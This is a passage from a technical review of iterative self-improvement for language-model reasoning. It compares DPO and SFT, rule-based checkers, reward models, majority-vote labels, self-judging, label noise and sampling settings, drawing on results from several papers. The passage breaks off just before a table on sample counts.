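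The rule is less reliable than its score of 11 out of 12 suggests, because Wu and colleagues derived it from this same table. They call it preliminary. No row has a coverage between 0.398 and 0.539, so any threshold in that range would fit equally well. Only four rows fall below that range, and three of those are for MATH.

The paper is also unclear about which problems it used to measure coverage. The main text defines coverage on the test set, but an appendix mentions the training set, and the numbers fit the training set better. LLaMA-2-7B has a coverage of 0.539 on MBPP but solves only 19.0% of the test problems. If the threshold is applied to the starting test accuracy instead, the rule fails in four rows rather than one. Anyone using the rule should therefore measure coverage on the training problems, which also supply the preference pairs.

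Zhong and colleagues' results provide an independent check of the rule. They compared three rounds of Pang and colleagues' method, DPO with the NLL term, with three rounds of SFT on the model's own correct solutions. Their starting models had not been trained on most of the problems, so test accuracy should be close to coverage. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters started with accuracies between 64% and 84%, and DPO beat SFT at all three sizes, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. On the medical questions, the two smaller models started below 50% and SFT did better, which also fits the rule.

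The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model on the medical questions. It started at 62.5% accuracy, but SFT still raised it more than DPO did, to 65.3% against 64.3%. By the third round of DPO, accuracy had fallen below the starting point, to 60.6%. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of hard questions in the training data and to repetitive solutions. Some winning solutions may also have reached the right answer by a lucky guess, since the questions are multiple choice, although DPO did well on CSQA, which is multiple choice too.

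DPO may need higher coverage than SFT because of the squeezing effect. If the model is usually wrong, most of the probability taken from one wrong solution goes to other wrong solutions, whereas SFT directly raises the probability of a right solution.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the same single round of DPO on several models. Each model wrote eight solutions to every MATH training problem. A script checked only the final answers, then paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. The average below covers GSM8K, MATH-500 and two other math tests.

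| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 → 63.0 | 86.4 → 89.8 | 64.2 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.0 → 53.7 | 74.7 → 82.5 | 61.2 → 63.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.4 → 25.7 | 47.4 → 48.6 | 21.6 → 20.0 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the gain depends strongly on how capable the base model is. Wu and colleagues saw the largest GSM8K gain in their weakest model, LLaMA-2-7B, but this doesn't necessarily contradict that conclusion. LLaMA-2-7B made that gain with SFT, and it started at 41.6%, well within the range where a model both succeeds and fails.

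A lack of preference pairs probably does not explain LLaMA-3.1's result. The model solved 48.2% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in eight tries. If the training problems are about as hard, it should have had a few thousand pairs.

The difficulty of the problems is a better explanation. DPO barely helped Wu and colleagues' LLaMA-3-8B on MATH either, but DPO training on GSM8K raised the same model's GSM8K accuracy from 66.4% to 71.0%. So Llama models can learn from DPO when the problems are easier for them.

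**Pretraining.** Qwen models may already reason in ways that further training can reinforce. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared pretrained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-3B checked its work and backtracked from dead ends much more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than even the far larger Llama-3.1-70B. When the two 3-billion-parameter models were trained further, Qwen improved dramatically as these habits became more common, while Llama showed little sign of them throughout. *OctoThinker* argues that mid-training, a further stage of pretraining on selected text, helps a model benefit from reinforcement learning.

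**Answer format.** Some gains come from learning to put answers in the format the verifier requires. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 48.6% on GSM8K and 6.0% on MATH-500 because it often left out the required tags. After training, it scored 90.1% and 71.6%. They acknowledge that the low starting scores reflect formatting rather than reasoning ability.

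Format may also have widened the gap between Qwen and LLaMA in Tu and colleagues' experiment. LLaMA-3.1 did not follow the required format until they fine-tuned it on step-by-step solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen2.5 needed only an instruction in the prompt. LLaMA's starting score therefore already included any benefit from learning the format, whereas some of Qwen's improvement during DPO may have come from learning it.

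Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Training on a memorized benchmark might just make the model better at recalling answers.

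Experiments with random or incorrect rewards add to the suspicion. *Checking the Checkers* recounts that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly found that rewarding wrong answers substantially improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B.

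Besides contamination, clipping could explain these results. Clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and it may strengthen habits that Qwen already has. DPO has no clipping, so clipping could not account for Tu and colleagues' gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, although it notes that Qwen's developers acknowledge possible contamination from MATH. According to *Checking the Checkers*, some non-Qwen models also gain from random rewards, and the cause is still unsettled.

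Tu and colleagues' results cannot separate these explanations. Qwen2.5-7B's largest gain, 10.0 points, was on MATH-500, the benchmark with the clearest signs of memorization. But it also gained 7.3 points on Chinese college entrance exam questions, so memorization of MATH-500 cannot fully explain its improvement. Before choosing a model because it has improved with this method, it makes sense to test it on problems published after its release and to count format errors separately from wrong answers.

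### When the problems are too hard or too easy

If coverage is too low, SFT on worked solutions can raise it before DPO begins. Wu and colleagues always started this way. But Tu and colleagues found that SFT lowered Qwen2.5's average score, probably because the solutions were worse than those the model could already write. A model that already follows the format and solves a fair share of the problems may be better off without SFT.

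Another option is to use easier problems. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) tested this with repeated SFT on the model's own correct solutions, not with DPO. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters started at 3.0% and 6.1% and ended slightly lower after three rounds. On the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, the 1B model rose from 18.9% to 36.1% and the 3B model from 37.0% to 54.4%. The GSM8K scores are far below those usually reported for these models, so the test conditions must have been unusually hard, but the contrast still shows how much problem difficulty matters.

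The number of problems matters too. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 GSM8K questions per round, but rose to 30.7% with 2,400.

Liu and colleagues also tried moving from easy to hard problems over three rounds, and compared this with an equal mix of easy, medium and hard problems in every round. They report results for ten types of problem, leaving out those where the order could make little difference. Training on only one level per round beat the equal mix on six of the ten. Drawing 60% of each round's problems from that round's level and 20% from each of the others beat the equal mix on all ten, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. It therefore seems wise to include some problems of every level in each round.

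Problems that are too easy for the model may still be useful. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* starts the model partway through one of its rare failed solutions, so that it succeeds only about half the time from there. Reinforcement learning from these starting points raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. The same approach might produce DPO pairs from easy problems, but the experiment did not test this.

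If the model never solves a problem, a human solution can serve as the winner, as in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs. But the model may assign the human solution a much lower probability than its own wrong one, and their argument for the NLL term does not cover this case.

### Corrections from a larger model

A larger model can also supply the winners. In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, the small model tries each of 700 arithmetic problems. If its answer or format is wrong, a larger model lists the mistakes and rewrites the solution. The corrected version becomes the winner and the small model's attempt the loser. After a DPO update, the small model tries the problem again, for up to five attempts. SFT on the correct solutions then reinforces what it has learned.

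Wang, Xie and colleagues used two teachers, Amazon Nova Premier and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format reliably from the start. The contest scores are pass@10, and AIME25 is the 2025 counterpart of AIME24.

| Test | Before | Nova as teacher | DeepSeek-R1 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| MATH-500 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| AMC23 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
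| AIME24 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| AIME25 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 40.7 | 53.3 | 40.7 |

The gain on GSM8K is solid for 700 problems and an estimated cost of $21.15, but the evidence for harder mathematics is weaker. The AIME25 rise from 20% to 30% reported in the paper's abstract is only three more problems out of 30, and the score fell with the other teacher. AMC23 and AIME24 scores fell with both teachers. The AIME25 and last-letter results in the abstract also come from different teachers, so no single trained model achieved both.

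Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also trained by SFT on the teacher's own solutions to the same 700 problems, to test whether the corrections added anything beyond copying the teacher. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, about the same as the full method's 90.1%, but 58.6% on MATH-500, against 71.6% for the full method. Learning from its own corrected mistakes may therefore help the model on harder problems, though this is the model with the format trouble, which could account for part of the gap.

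The small model may not have needed a teacher for these problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 73% of held-out problems with four-digit answers, the longest in the training set. At that success rate, eight tries would produce at least one right and one wrong solution 92% of the time. The experiments do not compare the teacher's corrections with the small model's own correct solutions, so it is unclear how much the teacher contributed.

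Corrected solutions can also contain bad reasoning. In 164 examples checked by hand, 23 of the first winning solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Repeated correction reduced that number to 8.

### When the data stop being self-generated

The methods covered so far differ in how much of each pair the model itself writes.

| Method | Who writes the winner | Who writes the loser |
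|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | The model | The model |
| Pang and colleagues on GSM8K | The model or a person | The model |
| *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* | A larger model | The small model |
| *LegalDrill* | A larger model | A larger model |

If a larger model writes the winning responses, the method is at least partly distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Its results are then weak evidence of how far a model can improve on its own. An initial round of SFT can also introduce distillation. Zhong and colleagues used self-generated pairs, but their models had first trained on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

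*LegalDrill* departs furthest from self-generated data, because a larger model writes both answers in each preference pair. The small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, first answer legal questions, and the larger model turns their mistakes into general instructions for making similar ones, such as ignoring the time frame when working out a limitation period. The larger model then follows one of these instructions to write a wrong answer to a question, and writes a corrected version.

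The small model also helps determine which pairs to keep. It estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and the difficulty score is its estimate for the loser minus its estimate for the winner. If it gives the loser 0.7 and the winner 0.4, the score is 0.3. A pair stays in the training set if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. This selects pairs that the small model ranks incorrectly, even if it would never have generated the winner itself.

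The results depended heavily on the teacher. On questions about privacy policies, Qwen3-1.7B began at 47% accuracy. It reached 85% when taught by Qwen3-30B, which scored 83%, but only 60% when taught by GPT-4o, which scored 67%.

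## Marking the answers: known answers, majority votes and reward models

The loop has to mark the model's solutions before it can build a preference pair. A script can compare each final answer with a known one, a reward model can score each solution, a majority vote can select the most common answer among the model's solutions, or the model can judge its own solutions. Methods later in this list need less outside information but are more likely to mark the model's own mistakes as correct.

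### Known answers

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a solution, normalises it and compares it with the known answer. The prompt usually asks the model to put its answer in a box or after a set phrase so that the checker can find it. Normalising removes differences that don't matter, such as spaces and dollar signs. The checker may then compare the two answers as strings, as numbers within a small tolerance, or as algebraic expressions.

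A checker can reject a correct answer at any of these steps. If a solution to Natalia's problem ends with "72 clips." and the known answer is 72, a checker that compares strings will reject it unless it first strips the unit and the full stop. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers handle units poorly. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one checker rejects f(x) = 2x because the model put it in a box.

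In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote thousands of correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. Two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Under its default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections, so much of the problem is easy to fix. One checker also consistently accepted wrong answers that were within 0.01% of the known answer. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, but rejects 9,998 when the answer is 9,999.

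Models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates, so Xin's percentages don't apply directly to training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on real solutions to mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. An accepted answer can still rest on faulty reasoning, and the number of such cases grows as the model writes more solutions.

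In DPO, a correct solution that the checker rejects becomes a loser. This matters most on problems the model always solves, which should supply no pairs. Suppose the checker rejects each correct solution 10.4% of the time, the rate *Checking the Checkers* reports for one rule-based checker on MATH-500. If these errors were independent, a set of eight correct solutions would contain at least one false loser 58% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because wrong rejections tend to cluster on the same problems. Both solutions in such a pair are correct and may differ only in how they present the answer, so the model can learn at most formatting from them. The pair also resembles the pairs of refusals that did so much harm in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

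Checking rejected answers a second time can recover some that were correct. In reinforcement learning, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to re-check only the answers a rule had rejected raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. The same check should take little compute in DPO, which marks its solutions once per round.

### Reward models

An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, while a process reward model scores each step. Tu and colleagues trained one of each for every base model they tested. They used Qwen2.5-7B to generate four solutions to each GSM8K and MATH training problem, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 to mark every step. They kept a solution only if it reached the known answer with no steps marked faulty, or reached a wrong answer with at least one step marked faulty. They trained the process model on these step marks and the outcome model on pairs of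 right and wrong solutions.

The reward models then scored each base model's eight solutions per problem for DPO. The highest-scoring solution became the winner and the lowest-scoring one became the loser. For the process model, a solution's score is its lowest step score, so a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.2.

This rule ignores the known answer, so a wrong solution that looks sound can become a winner. Over time the model could learn to write wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly. To prevent this, the variant "PRM with offset" adds high-scoring wrong solutions as losers. If k of the eight solutions are right, it takes the k highest-scoring solutions and pairs any wrong ones among them with the highest-scoring right ones. For example, three solutions to Natalia's problem may be right, while the three highest-scoring solutions reach 72, 144 and 72, with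 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The wrong solution, which reaches 144, then becomes a loser and is paired with the one that scored 0.9.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests after one round of DPO.

| Marking method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Known answers | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Outcome reward model | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
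| Process reward model | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| PRM with offset | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

The offset method beat known answers by 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Qwen2.5-3B all four methods finished within 0.4 points of one another. Gaps this small could be due to chance. The offset method also can't replace known answers, because it needs them to find the high-scoring wrong solutions. Tu and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3 itself, a very large model, to choose the pairs for Qwen2.5-7B. The average was 63.2, only slightly higher than with a script that compares final answers.

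### Training the reward model alongside the generator

A fixed reward model may become less accurate as the model it scores changes. Tu and colleagues therefore updated both models over three rounds, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. In each round, they used the process reward model to choose the pairs for DPO. The new generator then answered the MATH training problems again, DeepSeek-V3 marked the steps, and the researchers used these marks to update the reward model for the next round.

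The generator's average score rose from 62.7 after the first round to 64.0 after the second and 65.8 after the third. About 60% of this 3.1-point rise came from Minerva-Math, one of the four tests, where accuracy went from 26.5% to 34.2%. GSM8K accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

The reward model's score also rose on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find faulty steps, from 73.6 before the first round to 80.0 after the third. Nearly all of this improvement was on GSM8K and MATH problems. On the two harder sets, the score moved from 73.0 to 73.6 and from 81.8 to 81.5.

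Tu and colleagues describe this as mutual improvement, but they did not run three rounds with a fixed reward model for comparison, so it is unclear how much the reward model's updates helped the generator. DeepSeek-V3, which is almost 100 times the size of the small model, also labeled the steps of about 7,500 solutions per round. The small model wrote every solution it trained on, but much of the information about which steps were wrong came from DeepSeek-V3.

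### Majority votes

If nobody knows the answers, the model's own solutions can vote on them. Voting relies on correct solutions agreeing with one another while mistakes scatter over many different answers. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turned this idea into a training method, SCPO, with four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. Each solution gets one vote for every solution that has the same final answer, including itself.
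2. A solution with the most common answer becomes the winner, and one with the least common answer becomes the loser.
3. The script drops the problem if the winner has too few votes. The threshold is half the votes in the first round. In the second it is 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH.
4. Training uses DPO with the NLL term, but multiplies the loss for each pair by the winner's votes minus the loser's votes, divided by the number of solutions.

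If five of eight solutions to Natalia's problem reach 72, two reach 144 and one stops at 24, the winner is one of the five and the loser is the one that stops at 24. The winner's five votes exceed the first-round threshold of four, and the pair's weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The model also writes new problems in the style of the training set, and the threshold removes those where its answers disagree too much.

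Prasad and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for two rounds and compared SCPO with other sources of labels. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Labels and training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Reward model, DPO with NLL term | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Majority votes, SFT | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Majority votes, SCPO | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Known answers, DPO with NLL term | 64.3 | 20.3 |
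| Known answers and majority votes | 66.6 | 20.5 |

SCPO came within a percentage point of training with known answers on both tests, but in the second round it also used thousands of extra problems that the model had written. The run with known answers didn't use these. The first round on GSM8K is a cleaner comparison because neither run used extra problems. SCPO scored 61.0% in that round, and training with known answers scored 61.4%. On MATH, only about 600 of the original problems passed the first-round threshold, so most of the pairs came from problems the model had written.

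The method still uses some known answers. Prasad and colleagues used about 800 problems with answers from each dataset to choose the threshold and decide which version of the model to keep.

The reward model, a publicly available one called ArmoRM, did much worse than voting on GSM8K, even though it had trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles outside its training data, training on its labels lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 11.6% to 11.3%, while two rounds of SCPO raised it to 18.1%. An off-the-shelf reward model is a riskier source of labels than reward models like Tu and colleagues', which may have done better because they learned from Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to the same kinds of problem.

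The threshold trades the number of pairs against their quality. The table shows the results of one round on MATH. The accuracy gap is how much more often the winners were correct than the losers, in percentage points.

| Share of votes needed | Pairs | Accuracy gap | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 700 | 68 | 14.8 |

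Requiring 70% of the votes gave the cleanest pairs but the lowest accuracy, probably because so few pairs were left. Weighting the pairs by their votes also helped, adding 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH in the first round. *RESTRAIN* (2025) independently supports both the vote threshold and the weighting. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the chance that the most common answer was correct fell almost linearly with its vote count.

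Zhong and colleagues also found that doing without known answers did little harm. If a failed solution mentions the right answer partway through, their method, HSIR, cuts it off there and has the model give its final answer at once. HSIR also discards correct solutions whose steps repeat one another. With known answers and three rounds of DPO, it raised the average accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and medical questions from 62.45% to 73.35%, compared with 68.00% for Pang and colleagues' method.

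Zhong and colleagues tested HSIR without known answers by treating the majority answer among the starting model's solutions as correct. Average accuracy after one round was 68.59%, compared with 69.16% using known answers. Both runs used SFT rather than DPO, so a wrong label could not make a correct solution the rejected one in a preference pair. One round is also too few to show whether errors build up.

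Cutting solutions short can reward something close to a guess, even when the answer is known. In one example from the paper, the model switches between two options on a medical question, and HSIR cuts the solution off at "perhaps the answer is D", which happens to be right. If the target were a wrong majority answer, the same step would cut other solutions off at that answer and create more training examples of the mistake.

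### When the majority is wrong

Voting fails if the model's most common answer is wrong, and a larger vote makes the wrong label more likely. If the model doubles 48 instead of halving it on 60% of its tries at Natalia's problem, it reaches 144 on those tries and 72 on the other 40%. The chance that 144 wins the vote is then 68% with 5 solutions, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of error from an unlucky sample. With two possible answers and a chance ρ of the right one, the probability that a vote among m solutions disagrees with the model's true majority is at most

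exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

The chance that the majority vote differs from the answer the model gives most often shrinks quickly as the number of samples, m, grows. More samples don't help when the model's most frequent answer is wrong, and without outside information such an answer can look just as reliable as a correct one.

Training then makes the mistake more likely. Suppose β is 1, the majority answer gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, and each round's model becomes the next reference model. Under the formula for the ideal model, the chance of reaching 72 falls from 40% to 20% after one round, 8% after two and 3% after three. If the responses had been marked against a known answer, the first round would have raised that chance to 64%.

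SCPO's safeguards would slow this down at first. When the votes split 60% to 40%, the pair's weight is only 0.2. But if 144 later gets 80% of the votes, the weight rises to 0.6 and the answer passes even the 70% threshold.

Wrong majorities are common on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME24 problems, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. In one reinforcement learning run on majority labels, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

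The problem also appears with SFT. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small vision-language model became less accurate after repeated training on its own majority answers. The paper suggests that the model's solutions were too similar, so each round reinforced its early mistakes.

Wilson (2026) argues in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong majority votes usually do little damage. Because all problems share the same parameters, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem at practical batch sizes. A wrong label therefore matters only if the errors on many problems push the parameters in the same direction. In gradients from five models, Wilson found no more agreement among the majority-vote errors than among random rewards, and the overall update closely matched the update from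 known answers.

This weakens the example above, which treats Natalia's problem in isolation. Training on other problems may correct the model if it misreads "half as many" only in this one, but the errors reinforce each other if it makes the same mistake whenever the phrase appears. Wilson's result could explain why one or two rounds of voting work so well, but longer runs may still collapse if errors become more alike during training.

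DPO may also be more vulnerable than reinforcement learning to wrong majority labels. *Checking the Checkers* describes a reinforcement learning run in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Most wrong solutions did not match the wrong majority answer, so they still correctly received no reward. DPO cannot benefit as much from this, because every pair needs a winner, which is wrong whenever the majority answer is wrong.

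In another reinforcement learning study, obtaining answers for just 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

### The model as its own judge

A model can also mark its own solutions by reading them and judging whether they are right. This needs neither known answers nor agreement between solutions, but it is the least reliable method for small models. A model that misreads "half as many" while solving a problem may well misread it again while checking. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models struggle to judge their own answers to problems with a single correct solution, and say this is why Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method does not work for reasoning.

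Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those error rates, if the solver gets a problem right 80% of the time, 91% of the solutions the judge accepts would be correct. If the solver gets it right only 20% of the time, just 38% would be. On these harder problems, where the model has most to learn, most of the preferred solutions in the training pairs would therefore be wrong.

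Judges need to be highly accurate. In one reinforcement learning study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. Verifier size also matters, at least on programming tasks, where the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

The main evidence for self-judging comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had 7- and 72-billion-parameter models compare their own reasoning steps. Both judged steps well after initial training that included example judgements from o1, and their judgement improved further as they got better at mathematics. So a small model can learn to judge reasoning, though here it needed o1's examples first.

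Using the model's confidence instead of a written judgement has the same problem. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) argues that a model's confidence in its own solutions is unstable and often too high, so it trains a separate classifier on a small number of labelled solutions.

### How much random error DPO tolerates

Tu and colleagues directly tested the effect of marking errors by swapping the winner and loser in each pair with a set probability. They used pairs from the offset method, trained Qwen2.5-7B for one round, and measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. Swapping a small share of pairs did little harm, but accuracy dropped significantly when more were swapped. With up to 30% of pairs swapped, training still separated winners from losers fairly steadily. At 70% and 100%, training slowed and the separation collapsed.

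The DPO gradient explains much of this. At the start of training, swapping the preferred and rejected solutions in a pair reverses its gradient without changing the size. If a fraction p of the pairs is swapped, the average gradient is therefore 1 − 2p times its normal strength, which is 80% with a tenth of the pairs swapped, 40% with three tenths and zero with half. Above one half, training favours the wrong solutions.

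Swapped pairs also limit how far training can go. As the model learns to rank right solutions above wrong ones, the σ factor shrinks for the correct pairs and grows for the swapped ones. If nothing distinguishes the swapped pairs from the correct ones, their gradients cancel when the gap in implicit reward reaches log((1 − p)/p). With β at 0.1, the gap in log-probability is then about 22 when p is 10% and 8.5 when p is 30%, so the model can still learn a lot when there is a little random noise.

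Results from reinforcement learning suggest that some models tolerate incorrect rewards better than others. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Real marking errors are rarely random, however. A checker that cannot handle a final full stop rejects every answer that ends with one, and a wrong majority answer is by definition the one the model already gives most often. Using the model's own wrong answers as labels imitates these errors more closely than random swaps do. In reinforcement learning tests that used such labels, accuracy fell steadily as their share grew.

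## How many answers to sample and which to pair

After choosing a verifier, researchers must decide how many solutions to sample per problem, how varied they should be, and which correct and incorrect solutions to pair. Sampling more solutions adds harder problems to the training data, but it also adds more lucky guesses, because the less often a model truly solves a problem, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that are correct only by luck.

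### Common settings

Pang and colleagues sampled 20 or 30 solutions to each problem and built 10 to 20 pairs from them.

| Problems | Solutions per problem | Temperature | Pairs per problem | Pairs per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30 | 0.8, then 1.3 from round three | 10 | 55,000–60,000 |
| MATH | 20 | 0.8, then 1.0 in round three | 15 | about 75,000 |
| ARC science questions | 30 | 0.8, then 1.3 in round three | 20 | 20,000, then 11,000, then 5,000 |

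Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model divides its score for each possible next token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. With only two possible tokens, one that has a 10% chance at a temperature of 1 has a 6% chance at 0.8 and a 16% chance at 1.3. Pang and colleagues raised the temperature in later rounds, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions as the model improved. They still got too few on the science questions. At 20 pairs per question, the 5,000 pairs in the third round came from only about 250 of the 7,700 training questions.

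Their script pairs right and wrong solutions in order, and returns to the top of a list when it runs out. On GSM8K, a problem with 24 right and 6 wrong solutions yields ten pairs with ten different winners, but four of the losers appear twice. A fixed number of pairs gives every usable problem the same weight, whereas matching every right solution with every wrong one gives more weight to problems of medium difficulty. The drawback of a fixed number is that if the verifier accepts only one of 30 solutions to a hard science question, that solution is the winner in all 20 pairs, even if it was a guess.

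Making more pairs helps a little. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.8%. A second round with new solutions took it to 78.0%.

There is also a reason to remove duplicates before pairing. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, a DPO step changes an answer's probability in proportion to how often the answer appears in the data, so copies of a solution multiply its influence without adding information. An answer that never appears gets no direct update. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 50 tries, eight samples will miss it 85% of the time. *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used simple text-matching rules to remove duplicates, repetitive text and gibberish from the training data for a 32-billion-parameter model, and also dropped relatively short solutions.

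### Why hard problems bring lucky guesses

A verifier that checks only final answers accepts some solutions with bad reasoning. Let a be the model's true success rate on a problem, meaning the chance that a solution is sound. Let e be the chance that the verifier accepts an unsound solution, and assume that it accepts every sound one. Then a fraction a of all solutions are sound and accepted, and a fraction (1 − a)e are unsound and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are false positives is therefore

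(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

With e at 0.05, the share climbs steeply as problems get harder.

| True success rate | False positives among accepted solutions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 2% | 71% |

Sampling the same problem more times produces more accepted solutions but doesn't change the expected share of false positives among them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about models that keep trying until they pass a test. On two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests, weaker models had more false positives, and the best number of attempts was often below ten when false positives were penalized.

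Extra sampling does harm by changing which problems enter the data. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that when a problem yields its first accepted solution only on the Nth try, the expected share of false positives rises with N. If every value of a, the chance that a try is correct, is equally likely beforehand, as they assume, the share is Ne / (1 + Ne), where e is the chance that a wrong solution is accepted. With e at 0.05, that is 9% for two tries, 17% for four, 29% for eight and 44% for sixteen.

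These figures apply only to the newly added hard problems, so the share of lucky guesses across the whole training set rises more slowly. More sampling also adds easy problems, which the model solves several times before its first wrong solution, and the winners on those problems are mostly sound. Extra sampling should therefore add fewer lucky guesses for a strong model than for a weak one.

### Checking accepted solutions by hand

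Rao and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen3-8B, which wrote up to eight solutions to each problem. They grouped the problems by how many tries it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematics PhDs graded 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group. The table gives the percentage each grader judged to be false positives.

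| Grader | 2 tries | 3–4 tries | 5–8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 35% could be. Only one person graded each solution, so the agreement between graders is unknown.

Even in the easiest group, more than a quarter of the accepted solutions were false positives. The formula Ne / (1 + Ne) matches these figures when e is between about 0.12 and 0.19. Strict grading may explain part of this high rate. The language models were instructed to fail any solution with an unjustified jump, and if the mathematicians were equally strict, some of their false positives were incomplete rather than wrong.

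The language models found the same trend but only a quarter to a half as many false positives. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that open models struggle to find errors in intermediate steps. So a language model is a poor substitute for reading a sample of the winners by hand.

### Do more samples make the model better or worse?

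Rao and colleagues also ran four rounds of DPO with different numbers of samples. Each round used 40,000 problems, sampled solutions at a temperature of 1, and paired a random right solution with a random wrong one. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

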